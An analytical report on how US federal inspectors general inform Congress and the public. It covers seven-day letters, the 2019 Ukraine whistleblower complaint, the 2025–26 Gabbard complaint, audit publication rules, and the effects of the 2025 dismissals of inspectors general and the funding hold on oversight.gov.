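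This is decent evidence that an IG can keep Congress informed without sending a seven-day letter, but weaker evidence that nothing went unreported. Scovel was judging his own office against a threshold he was free to interpret, and an IG who had kept something serious from Congress would have had to admit it to the chairman of an oversight committee.

### Writing to Congress directly

Scovel's reply also suggests an explanation that has little to do with quiet settlements. Many IGs read their general duty to keep Congress informed as permission to write to a committee whenever they like, so they have less need of a letter that the agency head delivers up to a week later with a rebuttal attached.

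Several IGs have done this in disputes over access, the kind of problem that led to the EPA letter. FEDmanager's *OPM OIG Details Agency's Failure to Provide Documents in Letter to Congress* reports that the IG's office at the Office of Personnel Management wrote to two appropriations subcommittees about records the agency had withheld from a review begun in May 2020. The Washington Times (2022) reported that in June 2022 John Sopko, the special IG for Afghanistan reconstruction, complained to the Secretary of State, the head of the US Agency for International Development and lawmakers that officials had "unreasonably" refused his requests.

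Cuffari's March 2026 letter about obstruction at DHS, which Peters released, belongs to the same group. Cuffari cited a reporting requirement in an appropriations law rather than the seven-day provision. He conceded that the requirement had technically lapsed and relied instead on what he called an "inherent obligation" to tell Congress. He had first complained to Secretary Noem on 19 December 2025. Had that complaint been a seven-day letter, she would have had to send it to Congress by 26 December. Instead, the department's general counsel replied on 30 January, demanding further justification, and the committees heard from Cuffari on 2 March, 66 days after that deadline.

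The letter got attention quickly. Senator Tillis confronted Noem at a hearing the day after it arrived and threatened to hold up Senate business until officials answered his questions, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026). The timing of the hearing was lucky, so this is a poor guide to how fast Congress usually reacts.

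An agency head cannot delay a direct letter, but can stay silent about it. A seven-day letter makes the head handle the complaint personally and creates an occasion to answer it. Cuffari's letter did include the department's side, because the general counsel's office had asked him to pass on its reply if he went to Congress. Issa would probably have approved of direct letters, as he had urged IGs to give information directly to members of Congress instead of using the threat of doing so as leverage.

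### The erased Secret Service messages

A dispute at DHS in 2021 and 2022 is a reason to doubt that serious problems are always settled or reported by some route other than a seven-day letter. If they were, the rarity of these letters would hardly matter.

Cuffari's office was reviewing the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol when it learned that the Secret Service had erased text messages from around that day. He reportedly knew by May 2021. Congress learned of it about 14 months later, from a one-page letter dated 13 July 2022. *DHS Watchdog Nixed Alert to Congress About Purged January 6 Texts*, by POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability, reports that staff had drafted five paragraphs about the erased messages for the semiannual report that reached Congress in June 2022. The final version had two sentences about delayed access to records and did not mention the erasure.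 Two House committee chairs then cited the seven-day provision in a letter to Cuffari (House Oversight Committee, 2022).

Cuffari did tell Congress in two semiannual reports that DHS or the Secret Service was delaying his review, as The Intercept's *DHS Jan. 6 Investigators Raised Alarm About Being Stonewalled Last Year* (2022) pointed out in his defence. The same article suggests that he may have held back details because his inquiry into the Secret Service was criminal. Under section 405, that would be a good reason to keep them from the public, but not from Congress.

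Mayorkas, then the Secretary, denied that the department had obstructed anyone and complained that Cuffari's semiannual report gave no specifics. A seven-day letter could also have dealt with that complaint, because Cuffari would have had to describe a particular problem and Mayorkas could have answered him in the same package.

The case also shows why IGs' claims to have resolved a problem need checking. In October 2021 Cuffari wrote to another IG that he was pleased to have worked through the access problems, and he could honestly have said the same in a survey at the time. But his next semiannual report, covering the six months to March 2022, described the Secret Service's delays as still under discussion.

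### Evidence that would settle the argument

GAO's explanation is about whether agencies fix serious problems, while Issa's complaint is about whether Congress hears of them. Both could be right if an agency fixes a problem without any committee finding out, so more counts of seven-day letters would do little to resolve the disagreement.

A better test would need three dates for each serious problem: when the IG learned of it, when Congress first heard of it by any route, and when the agency fixed it. If agencies fixed most problems within a few weeks, that would strongly support GAO's explanation. If committees typically waited many months to hear, Issa would be right that the practice leaves Congress uninformed, even about problems that agencies eventually fixed. If committees usually got an early phone call or briefing, as Scovel described, the lack of formal letters would do little harm.

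The choice of cases matters a great deal because the famous ones will make any IG system look bad. The Las Vegas conference and the erased messages became famous partly because Congress learned of them late, while problems that an IG settled in a week leave almost no public trace. A fairer sample would start with every significant problem in one year's semiannual reports and trace each one back through the IG's files. This would still miss anything an IG kept out of the semiannual report, as Cuffari did with the erased messages, so committee staff should add the serious problems they first learned about from the press.

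GAO's survey asked IGs whether they had sent a seven-day letter. To test its explanation more directly, GAO could also ask how often they had drafted or threatened one and what the agency did next. Sheehan's email of 24 October 2019 would count as a threat that failed within its four-day deadline. If IGs reported dozens of threats followed by prompt fixes, the letter would be useful even when nobody sent it. If they hardly ever threatened one, fear of the letter could not explain why problems get fixed.

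## The 2019 Ukraine complaint and the withheld report to Congress

IGs use seven-day letters to report their own findings to Congress. Intelligence employees have a similar procedure for their own complaints, but in 2019 an acting agency head declined to send Congress a complaint about President Trump. The Justice Department backed him, and the IG accepted that its advice was binding. The IG could still tell Congress that a complaint existed and had not been sent, and the complaint was public 17 days after he did.

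### The urgent-concern procedure

An intelligence employee who hands classified evidence to the wrong person can lose a security clearance or face prosecution, even if the evidence shows serious wrongdoing. In 1998, Congress created a lawful way for employees to report such wrongdoing to its intelligence committees. In 2010, it created an inspector general for the whole Intelligence Community. This inspector general works under the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies and offices.

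Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, an employee reports an "urgent concern" to the inspector general (IG), who has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible". If it does, the IG sends it to the director, who has seven calendar days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees with any comments. The IG must tell the employee about each step within three days.

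An urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or breach of law in the "funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity". Lying to Congress about such an activity and retaliating against someone for reporting an urgent concern also qualify, but disagreements about policy do not.

If the IG does not find the complaint credible, or fails to pass it on accurately, the employee may go to the committees directly. The employee must first notify the director through the IG, then obtain and follow the director's instructions for contacting the committees securely. The law sets no deadline for those instructions, and no court may review what the director or the IG does under the procedure.

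As worded, the law lets a whistleblower take a complaint directly to Congress if the IG rejects it, but not if the IG accepts it and the director withholds it from Congress. Congress seems to have assumed that no director would do that.

### From complaint to publication in 45 days

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence employee complained to the IG, Michael Atkinson, about a 25 July call between Trump and the president of Ukraine. The employee had not heard the call, but White House officials had described it to them. The employee believed that Trump had pressed the Ukrainian president for investigations that would help Trump's 2020 re-election campaign.

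Atkinson used all 14 days. He found some signs that the complainant favoured a rival candidate but still judged the complaint credible and urgent. On 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director, whose seven days ended on 2 September.

Maguire did not forward the complaint. His office consulted the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which gives authoritative legal advice within the executive branch. On 3 September, OLC advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern and that Maguire therefore had no duty to send it.

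On 9 September Atkinson told the leaders of the House committee that he had received a complaint he found credible and urgent, and that Maguire had not passed it on (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). He did not reveal what the complaint alleged. The next day the committee's Democratic chairman, Schiff (2019), accused Maguire of withholding it unlawfully, and on 13 September Schiff issued a subpoena.

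Atkinson wrote again on 17 September, reporting that he and Maguire were at an "impasse" (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). He had asked permission to tell the committees at least the general subject of the complaint, and Maguire had not given it. Schiff published both letters on 19 September. By then, according to PBS News' *Read what the inspector general said about the urgent whistleblower concern* (2019), The Washington Post had reported that the complaint described a "promise" by Trump to a foreign leader.

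The White House released its record of the call on 25 September. The complaint became public on 26 September, 45 days after the employee filed it and 24 days after Maguire's deadline.

### Two legal questions and a claim of privilege

The dispute was over whether the complaint fit the definition of an urgent concern and who had the authority to decide. Lawyers on both sides tended to argue these questions together, but the executive branch had a better case on the first than on the second.

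At the time, the definition of an urgent concern covered only intelligence activities "within the responsibility and authority" of the director. The Office of Legal Counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) argued that a president's call to a foreign leader was diplomacy. It reasoned that the President is not part of the Intelligence Community as Congress defined it, and that the call's purpose was not to gather intelligence. On this view, the IG's job is "to watch the watchers", and he should refer possible crimes elsewhere in government to the Justice Department. The department's Criminal Division had received the complaint, though this meant that an allegation about the President went to a department whose leaders he could dismiss.

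Atkinson replied that protecting elections from foreign interference was among the director's most important responsibilities. Trump had ordered the director to report on such interference after each federal election. An official who sought foreign help in an election might also become vulnerable to foreign pressure. These are good reasons for a director to care about the allegation, but they do not quite make the call part of the "operation" of an intelligence activity. The council that represents federal IGs suggested another basis, the allegation that White House lawyers had misused a computer system meant for highly classified intelligence by storing the record of the call on it. The Office of Legal Counsel answered that Atkinson had not relied on this allegation and that it knew of no rule against using the system that way.

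On the second question, the IGs' council argued that Congress had entrusted the decision to the IG. In a reply of 25 October, the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) pointed out that the only decision the statute expressly gave the IG was whether a complaint was credible. The statute did not say who should decide whether a complaint was an urgent concern, so every official with duties under it had to check that it applied. Officials normally read laws this way, and a director could hardly be obliged to send the committees a complaint about, for example, the office canteen just because an IG had labelled it urgent.

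The seven-day timetable suggests otherwise, because it gives the director enough time to write comments but not to reopen the IG's decision. A director who disagrees can say so in those comments. Atkinson also said that in the past the director had sent complaints to the committees even when the IG had found that they were not urgent concerns, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading.

The executive branch also raised a constitutional objection. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2019) told the committees that the complaint contained confidential and possibly privileged communications by people outside the Intelligence Community, which the director had no authority to release on his own. It cited the Clinton and Obama administrations, which had both insisted that the President may control the disclosure of classified information to Congress. The Justice Department's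 opinion mentioned such concerns but did not rest on them. Atkinson seemed to accept that a director might hold a complaint back for a classification review or a proper claim of privilege, but he objected to withholding it for other reasons.

Atkinson also worried that someone who filed a complaint in good faith might lose the procedure's legal protection against retaliation if the complaint turned out not to be an "urgent concern." Maguire had promised to protect the complainant, but Atkinson noted that nobody could enforce a personal promise. The Office of Legal Counsel replied that other laws protect intelligence employees who report wrongdoing to an IG, whether or not it is an urgent concern.

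### Telling Congress that a complaint exists

Atkinson thought the Justice Department's advice was wrong but followed it, so he never sent the committees the complaint. His second letter relied on a separate provision. If an IG cannot resolve a difference with the director that affects the IG's duties, the IG must immediately notify the intelligence committees directly and report on it. This duty does not depend on the definition of an urgent concern. A director who withholds a complaint can therefore create a dispute that the IG has to report.

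Once the committee knew about the complaint, it could demand a particular document from a particular official and ask why a deadline had passed. Without Atkinson's notice, it might not have known there was anything to demand.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which opposed compulsory transmission, later wrote that the notice had "led directly to" Trump's decision to release the complaint, Atkinson's letter about it and the record of the call. This is useful evidence, but the office had a reason to emphasise the point, because letting directors withhold complaints would seem less dangerous if notice alone could get a complaint released.

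Other circumstances also helped make the notice effective. The press reported part of the complaint's substance a week before the complaint came out, and Democrats controlled the House committee while a Republican was President. Maguire had also supported Atkinson's decision to notify Congress, so the 2019 case doesn't show what would happen if a director tried to stop the notice as well as withhold the complaint.

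Complainants have had a narrower version of the same right since 2014. They may tell members or staff of the intelligence committees that they have made a submission to the IG and give its date, but the right does not cover the submission's contents.

On 3 April 2020 Trump wrote to the intelligence committees that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Atkinson and would remove him in 30 days. President Obama had used the same phrase about Gerald Walpin in 2009. On 4 April Trump told reporters that Atkinson had done a "terrible job" and had taken a "fake report" to Congress. Atkinson said it was hard not to think that he had lost the President's confidence by doing his legal duty. Trump's remarks support that explanation, although Atkinson had told Congress only that a complaint existed, and Trump himself had released the complaint.

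Trump also put Atkinson on leave immediately, so he could not keep working during the 30 days' notice. Since December 2022, a President generally cannot suspend this IG during the notice period unless he or she finds that the IG's presence at work poses one of several specified threats.

### How Congress changed the procedure

Congress has amended the procedure three times since 2019, and the current U.S. Code settles the main question in the IG's favour.

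| | In 2019 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a complaint is an urgent concern | Not stated | The IG alone, within the executive branch (since March 2022) |
| Which intelligence activities count | Those under the director's authority that involve classified information | Any federal intelligence activity that is a matter of national security (since December 2022) |
| When the IG's 14 days begin | When the IG receives the complaint | When the employee confirms an intention to report to Congress (since December 2024) |
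| Who may use the procedure | Current employees and contractors' staff | Former employees as well, about their time in service (since December 2024) |
| Director's deadline for forwarding a credible complaint | Seven days | Seven days |
| Director's deadline for giving an employee security instructions | None | None |

Under the current rules, Maguire could not have overruled Atkinson on whether the complaint was an urgent concern. He might still have argued that the call was not an intelligence activity, but only in his comments to the committees. The amendments do not resolve the claim of privilege, because a statute cannot remove a power that the Constitution gives the President. They also set no deadline for the director's security instructions, and a later complaint was held up waiting for them.

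### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In spring 2025 an intelligence employee complained about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. According to Whistleblower Aid (2026), the nonprofit whose lawyers represent the employee, the complaint alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes. It also alleged that a general counsel's office had failed, for political reasons, to report a possible crime to the Justice Department.

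The employee sent the IG's office a one-page complaint in mid-April and completed the submission on 21 May. In between, Gabbard placed one of her advisers in the IG's office, where he continued to report to her. Her press secretary said the adviser had found evidence of politicisation there. On 4 June the acting IG, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations were an urgent concern if true, but that she could not tell whether they were credible. Five days later, after receiving new evidence, she found that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she still could not assess the second. The employee's lawyers say nobody told their client about this second decision until February 2026, although the law requires notice within three days.

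Because Johnson had not found the complaint credible, the employee had to use the direct route, which depends on the director's instructions. The employee asked for them on 6 June, and the IG's office passed on the request that day and repeated it at least monthly, but received none. Gabbard approved delivery of the complaint on 30 January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*. Christopher Fox, who had succeeded Johnson, arranged for the "Gang of Eight" to read it and hand it back without taking notes. This group consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, dates their access to 2 February, 241 days after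 the employee asked for instructions.

PBS News' *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* reports that Gabbard's office attributed the delay to the extensive legal and security review that so many classified details had required. Fox partly supported this explanation, writing that the underlying intelligence report was the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern complaint, and that its originators would normally restrict it to oral briefings for the Gang of Eight. But that sensitivity is a better reason for delivering the complaint carefully than for letting eight months pass without instructions.

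Gabbard also said that her acting general counsel had never told her about the outstanding request. That might explain the delay in the summer and autumn of 2025. It is a less convincing explanation for the ten weeks after 21 November, when the employee's lawyers wrote to her by name, unless she didn't receive that letter either.

Her office had a stronger argument on the law, which sets no time limit for the instructions. It also conceded the right that had worked in 2019, saying the employee could already tell Congress of the "fact of" the complaint, though not its contents.

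This time the escalation right achieved much less. According to The Republic, Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the Gang of Eight had negotiated for six months to see the complaint, so its members had known of it since about August. But Republicans now controlled both intelligence committees and the White House, and the IG's office had doubted this complaint, whereas Atkinson had endorsed the one in 2019. After reading it, Tom Cotton, the Senate committee's Republican chairman, agreed that it did not appear credible. Disclosing that a complaint exists seems to have the most effect when the people told about it are both able and willing to pursue it.

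Even the February delivery was incomplete. Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote on 24 February that the complaint was heavily redacted and that the employee still had no instructions for meeting the committees. When members of the Gang of Eight asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, Gabbard's office refused to provide an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege. Warner and Himes asked whether the President had asserted it. Gabbard left office in June 2026.

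The IG's "sole authority" can also keep complaints from Congress. Fox wrote that he would not have called the Gabbard complaint an urgent concern himself, but that he had to respect his predecessor's decision. If Fox had made that decision, the employee would have had no direct route to Congress. A process chart in the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) shows the procedure ending as soon as the IG finds that a complaint is not an urgent concern.

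Fox's office received seven urgent-concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026, and none reached the director or Congress through the procedure. Fox decided that three were not urgent concerns. Two complainants were ineligible, one withdrew, and one case was still open. These outcomes may all be correct, and one of the three rejected complaints was about an individual employment dispute. But Fox rejected another partly because the complainant lacked first-hand knowledge of officials' intent. The complainant in 2019 had no first-hand knowledge of Trump's call, so a more sceptical IG might have stopped that complaint before it reached Maguire.

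## Public release of audit findings, and the dismissals of 2025

The semiannual report, the seven-day letter and the urgent-concern complaint all pass through an agency head before reaching Congress, but an audit report goes directly to the public. The IG posts it on the office's website within three days of giving the agency head the final version, and under the IG Act nobody at the agency can veto publication. For ordinary IG work, this is the quickest route to the public and the hardest for an agency to block. It is a weaker safeguard when the IG would rather not publish, which matters more now that President Trump has dismissed many IGs and chosen their successors.

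### Three days from the final version

The U.S. Code's *Information on websites of Offices of Inspectors General* requires inspectors general to post reports of their audits, inspections and evaluations, all of which examine programmes or operations. Each posted report must include a summary of its findings and be easy to search, download and print. The agency's homepage must have an "obvious" link to the inspector general's site.

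Another section of the U.S. Code sets the same three-day limit for any document that recommends corrective action. The IG must also send that document to the agency head, the congressional committees responsible for the agency, and anyone outside the office who asked for the work. Committees therefore don't have to wait for the agency head to forward the recommendations.

Investigations of individual people are different, because the posting rule for audits doesn't mention them. Unless an investigative report recommends corrective action, the IG can choose whether to publish it. (The semiannual report must at least describe closed investigations of senior employees that the IG kept from the public.)

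The three days begin when the IG submits a report "in final form", and neither section sets a deadline for finishing it. An IG can therefore leave an audit in draft for a year without breaking the three-day rule, though an agency can't lawfully stop the posting of a finished one.

### The Tomah report and the fight over records

In 2008, Congress first set a three-day limit for posting reports. Under the earlier version in the U.S. Code, the three days began when a report became "publicly available", so an IG who never released a report did not have to post it.

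According to Senator Tammy Baldwin's office, staff of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) IG began inspecting a VA medical centre in Tomah, Wisconsin, in 2011 and closed the work in March 2014 without giving the report to the people who had requested the inquiry. The VA's leaders in Washington were apparently unaware of the problems there. POGO's *Senate Report* describes a later review by a Senate committee's majority staff, which found that the IG's office had not adequately investigated or publicised misconduct at the centre.

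Senator Ron Johnson described one patient's case in a December 2015 debate, recorded in the Congressional Record as *Unanimous Consent Request* (2015). Thomas Baer went to Tomah with stroke-like symptoms, waited two or three hours, suffered strokes and died. His daughter told Johnson that she would never have taken him there if she had known about the centre's problems. Johnson did not say that the inspection had examined emergency care, so publishing it might not have changed her decision, but without publication patients could not judge for themselves.

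Johnson's committee amended a pending bill to make IGs' reports public and send their recommendations to Congress and whistleblowers. The Washington Examiner's *Senate committee approves measure to make inspectors general probes more accessible* reported that senators were also responding to the VA IG's refusal to share some reports with Congress promptly, including drafts about fraudulent scheduling of treatment.

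The same bill also dealt with a bigger dispute over which records IGs could see. In 2010 FBI lawyers began to argue that the Justice Department's IG had no right to certain legally protected records. In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel largely agreed, concluding that the IG Act's phrase "all records" did not necessarily cover material such as wiretap intercepts and grand jury transcripts. According to a New York Times article that Johnson placed in the Congressional Record, the wider dispute had slowed, stymied or closed at least 20 investigations across the government. The Commerce Department's IG, for instance, abandoned an audit of trade enforcement after the department's lawyers withheld business records as "proprietary". The Justice Department answered that it knew of no case in which its IG had requested protected records and not received them. The IG may have eventually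 received them all, but drug enforcement officials had taken more than 11 months to hand over emails about fatal raids in Honduras.

The U.S. Congress' *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* (2016) became law on 16 December 2016, a week after the Senate passed it. It started the three-day publication deadline when the IG submits a report to the agency head, so an IG could no longer avoid the deadline by keeping a finished report private. It also guaranteed access to agency records unless a statute expressly names the IG and limits that access, with separate rules for grand jury material. Publication depends on this access, since an IG can't publish findings from records the office never saw.

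### Offices outside the rule

Seven of the 70 statutory IGs work under separate laws, and none of those laws expressly requires them to post individual audits. The Congressional Research Service sets out their duties as follows:

| IGs | Post audits, inspections and evaluations | Post recommendations | Make semiannual reports public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 63 under the IG Act | Required | Required | Required |
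| Architect of the Capitol, Government Publishing Office, Library of Congress, Capitol Police | No express duty | Unclear | Required |
| GAO, CIA, Intelligence Community | No express duty | No express duty | No express duty |

Practice varies a good deal within these groups. GAO's IG posts audits anyway, while the Capitol Police IG's website lists only peer reviews of the office. The Intelligence Community's IG has no express duty to publish the semiannual report that showed what happened to recent urgent-concern complaints.

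### What stays secret, and who decides

The posting rules do not authorise an IG to publish anything that another law bars from disclosure. For the semiannual report and the seven-day letter, the U.S. Code specifically withholds permission to release information that an executive order protects for national defence or foreign affairs, or that is part of an open criminal investigation. Details of an investigation may be released if they are already in a public record.

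Whistleblowers have stronger protection, because an IG's office may not reveal their identities in these reports to the public or to Congress without their consent. People who report fraud through an IG's website can do so anonymously. If they give their names, the IG may disclose them without consent only when disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation.

A report can therefore be published with passages removed, as the Defense Department IG's January 2018 report on training the Afghan Air Force was. The IG publishes the redacted version, but another official may decide what must be removed. In February 2015 John Roth, the Homeland Security IG, described such a case to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which was considering the 2016 reforms. The committee's *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2015* (2015) summarises his complaint that the Transportation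 Security Administration (TSA) had unnecessarily delayed removing a classified designation from a report. Roth believed the report contained nothing sensitive, but the TSA controlled the marking, so he had to wait for an agency he was supposed to oversee to remove it.

The committee listed the case among agencies' attempts to interfere with IGs, along with a complaint that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had over-classified documents. The committee may have been too ready to take the IGs' side, because an auditor isn't always the best judge of what would help someone planning an attack. But an agency has an obvious reason to redact too much when a passage embarrasses it.

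Congress can sometimes see the whole report. Nothing in the IG Act permits withholding information from Congress, apart from certain tax records, so redactions in the public version do not justify redacting a committee's copy under the Act. An agency can still claim other grounds, such as executive privilege, which Gabbard's office cited in 2026. For contract audits with significant findings, Congress also required the agency head to supply a complete copy within 14 days if the chair or the senior minority member of a relevant committee asks in writing. The minority member's right is unusual, and it is valuable because a chair from the President's party may not want to ask.

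### A right of reply for companies and charities

Audits often name contractors, grantees and other private bodies, which can damage their reputations even when they are not the subject of the audit. Since December 2022, an IG who names such a body in any report other than an investigative one has had to notify it. The body then has 30 days from publication to send a written response, which the IG must attach to the report and to any copy on the office's website. It loses this right if it refused to give the IG information or assistance for the report.

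An organization named in an inspector general's report has 30 days from publication to respond. The response may only clarify or add context to the parts that name the organization. The IG checks the response for classified and other non-public information, which the IG can redact. Because the 30 days start at publication, a company can't use this right to delay a report or soften its wording. The drawback is that many readers will have seen the accusation before the reply appears. For one month after the law passed, organizations named in reports dating back to January 2019 could also ask to respond.

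### The dismissals

The publication rules depend on someone independent running the IG's office. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen IGs less than a week into his second term, according to American Oversight's *Trump’s Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*. The total had reached nearly 20 by June 2026, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026), and the Partnership for Public Service counts 11 of the 13 IGs at Cabinet departments among them. More than 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts were vacant, according to the watchdog group CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*.

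The IGs dismissed in January 2025 had had little time to publish anything about the new administration, so punishment for such reports can't explain most of those removals. It more plausibly explains some later ones. Paul Martin, the IG of the US Agency for International Development, was dismissed a day after his office released a report warning about the effects of dismantling the agency. Pasternak sees a close connection between removals and critical reports in several cases. The timing of Martin's dismissal suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it.

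The judge who found the January dismissals almost undoubtedly unlawful still declined to reinstate the IGs who sued, partly because Trump could give Congress notice and remove them again 30 days later. Even so, 30 days could matter to an IG with a nearly finished audit, who could use them to complete it, submit it to the agency head and post it. Without that time, whoever runs the office next decides whether to finish and publish the audit.

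Within 15 days of an inspector general's removal, the acting IG must send Congress a list of open work that gives each audit's subject, start date and expected time of completion. A committee could compare the list with the office's website a year later and ask about any audits that are missing. The list won't show whether a successor has weakened a report before publishing it.

### The council's money and oversight.gov

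IGs share a website for their reports, oversight.gov, because few people would check 70 separate sites for audits. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which coordinates and trains IGs and handles complaints against them, launched a test version in August 2017. Participation was voluntary, and 36 of 73 offices took part at first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Inspector General Community Launches Oversight.gov to Increase Accessibility to Reports* (2017). Congress made the site a legal requirement in December 2020. The U.S. Code requires the council to maintain it and most IGs to post reports there at the same time as on their own sites. Legislative-branch IGs may choose whether to do so.

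The site holds most IG reports issued since 2014 and a searchable database of open recommendations. IG offices upload their own reports, so the council does not decide what appears.

The council gets most of its money from contributions by IG offices, which go into a fund that doesn't expire each year. But it can't spend that money until the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases it. In September 2025 the council told Congress that OMB had decided not to release any for fiscal year 2026, although the account had funds available. CREW writes that this left the council "completely unable to operate", which affected oversight.gov and the dozens of IG websites and hotlines that the council hosts.

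An IG can comply with the three-day rule without oversight.gov by posting a report on the office's own site. An office whose site also runs on the council's servers doesn't have that option. OMB could therefore obstruct publication across many agencies at once without asking anyone to change a report.

Critics from both parties objected. Newhouse (2025), in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*, reported warnings that the administration's moves, including actions by the Defense Secretary, would discourage whistleblowers and watchdogs. In August 2026, after the hold, the Congressional Research Service described oversight.gov as a working database to which all IGs apparently post most or all of their public reports.

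House Republicans have since proposed to abolish the council. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*, reported in July that supporters of the measure relied on a critical review by GAO. GAO examined five of the council's misconduct investigations, which the law required the council to finish within 150 days. The quickest took 427 days and the slowest 1,246, and the council failed to send Congress some of the required updates.

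These are good reasons to reform how IGs investigate one another, but they have little to do with publishing audits. The law requires the council to maintain oversight.gov, so abolishing the council would mean finding the site another owner. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, an August 2026 news investigation by NOTUS, reports that the bill would move some of the council's work to OMB. If OMB also took over the website, the office that withheld the money in 2025 would run the main public collection of IG reports.

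### Fewer audits and investigations

The most systematic evidence of what has changed is a July 2026 study by the Partnership for Public Service, revised in August. The Partnership compared the number of reports that IGs at Cabinet departments listed in their semiannual reports for October 2025 to March 2026 with the average for 2020 to 2024. The offices issued 15% fewer audit reports on average and 25% fewer investigative reports.

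The averages hide large differences. Eleven departments issued fewer audits and two issued more, with the Education Department's IG down 66%. Eight of the 11 departments with figures on investigations issued fewer investigative reports. The three steepest falls came at the offices that had lost the largest shares of their staff:

| IG's office | Change in staff, December 2024 to May 2026 | Change in investigative reports |
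|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

If staffing had nothing to do with output, the chance that the same three of 11 offices would top both lists would be 1 in 165. This makes a connection likely, but the cuts may not have caused the fall. For example, new leaders who wanted fewer investigations might have let investigators leave.

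The 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025 is a more serious complication, because it took up 24% of the six-month study period. An office that stopped work completely for those days and otherwise kept its usual pace would issue about 24% fewer reports. That is more than the average fall in audits and almost as large as the average fall in investigative reports. The Partnership's August revision accounted for the shutdown's effect on when semiannual reports came out, but not for its effect on the number of audits and investigations.

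The shutdown probably explains less than that calculation allows. Audits take months, so some offices could have caught up by March, and a government-wide shutdown can't easily explain why Education's count fell by 66% while two departments issued more. A count for April to September 2025, after the first dismissals but before the shutdown, would help separate the causes.

The baseline years, 2020 to 2024, included huge spending on pandemic relief, which gave IGs unusual amounts of fraud to investigate. The comparison presumably leaves out Homeland Security, because the semiannual report with its figures was still missing in mid-August. That department's IG has had some of the worst disputes over access.

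More staff losses may follow if Congress accepts President Trump's budget. The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* found that he had proposed cuts of 28% for the IG offices at Justice and Interior, but only 2% at Health and Human Services and 6% at Defense. It noted that Trump had recently appointed the IGs at the last two. That looks like favouritism, although the State Department's IG office, which had no Senate-confirmed leader in August, also faced a cut of only 4%. Congress has so far declined to cut IG funding on average, despite repeated requests.

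### The emphasis on fraud

The administration denies that it has weakened oversight. A White House spokeswoman told NOTUS that Trump was "restoring integrity and transparency" after earlier administrations had neglected them, and called his nominees highly qualified. Several new IGs have promoted their part in what the administration calls its "war on fraud". Government Executive reported in July 2026 that IGs were trying to prevent fraud instead of just responding to it, and that one acting IG had called this "the best time to be in the inspector general community".

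Preventing fraud is a sensible aim that could lower the number of reports without lowering the value of the work. If an IG's analysts persuade an agency to block a million false claims before it pays them, they may save more money than a hundred investigations would, but publish one report or none. The Partnership concedes that its figures "track counts, not content", so a review of one clinic counts as much as a review of a whole department. The Partnership sees little reason to think that the offices have switched to fewer, more ambitious reports, but it didn't grade the reports to find out.

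Still, an IG who emphasises fraud would normally be expected to produce more investigations, or at least more results from them. In the second half of fiscal year 2024, the four offices where the number of investigative reports later fell most reported a total of 200 arrests, 189 convictions and $155 million saved or recovered. The same figures for 2026 would be a fairer test than the number of reports. If they held steady, the new IGs could reasonably claim to be achieving as much with fewer reports, though prosecutions can take years, so some of the results would reflect their predecessors' work.

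### Cuts before publication

The counts also don't show what an IG removed from a report before publication. NOTUS interviewed 11 current and former employees of IG offices, most of them unnamed, and obtained drafts from the VA. The interviews can't show how common a practice is, because people who dislike their new boss may be more likely to talk to a reporter. The drafts are better evidence, and the VA's IG confirmed several of the changes.

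Trump chose that IG, Cheryl Mason, after she served as a senior adviser to the VA Secretary, Doug Collins. According to the drafts, she struck entire sections from at least one report before publication. The sections covered how losing primary care doctors affects the VA's health system. Employees thought the sections belonged in the report, but Mason told them the material was outside its scope. She also said medical staff who raised concerns about shortages were offering their "perception", and that including it amounted to "hearsay".

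An IG may edit a weak draft, and auditors do sometimes stray from their subject. But Mason also said she was waiting for the department to clarify its workforce goals before raising concerns about staffing cuts. Patients could be waiting longer for a doctor in the meantime, whatever those goals turned out to be.

Mason made two other changes that affect who hears about a problem and how soon. Her office used to publish preliminary alerts about especially alarming findings. Two people told NOTUS that she ended the alerts after Collins's office complained that they distracted senior staff. Mason confirmed ending them and called them burdensome and ineffective. The office also used to give the veterans' committees in Congress a week's notice of a report and offer a briefing on anything unusual. Mason now briefs the committees only as a report comes out, and only if they ask. She told NOTUS that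 she passes Collins's concerns to her staff but that she alone makes the final decisions, and that her office remains independent.

None of this clearly violates the publication rules, which don't require preliminary alerts or early briefings. The rules apply to the final version, which the IG controls. Cuts that an IG makes to a draft are also harder to detect than an agency's redactions, because the published report looks complete. Readers can see where an agency has blacked out a paragraph, and a committee can ask for the full text.

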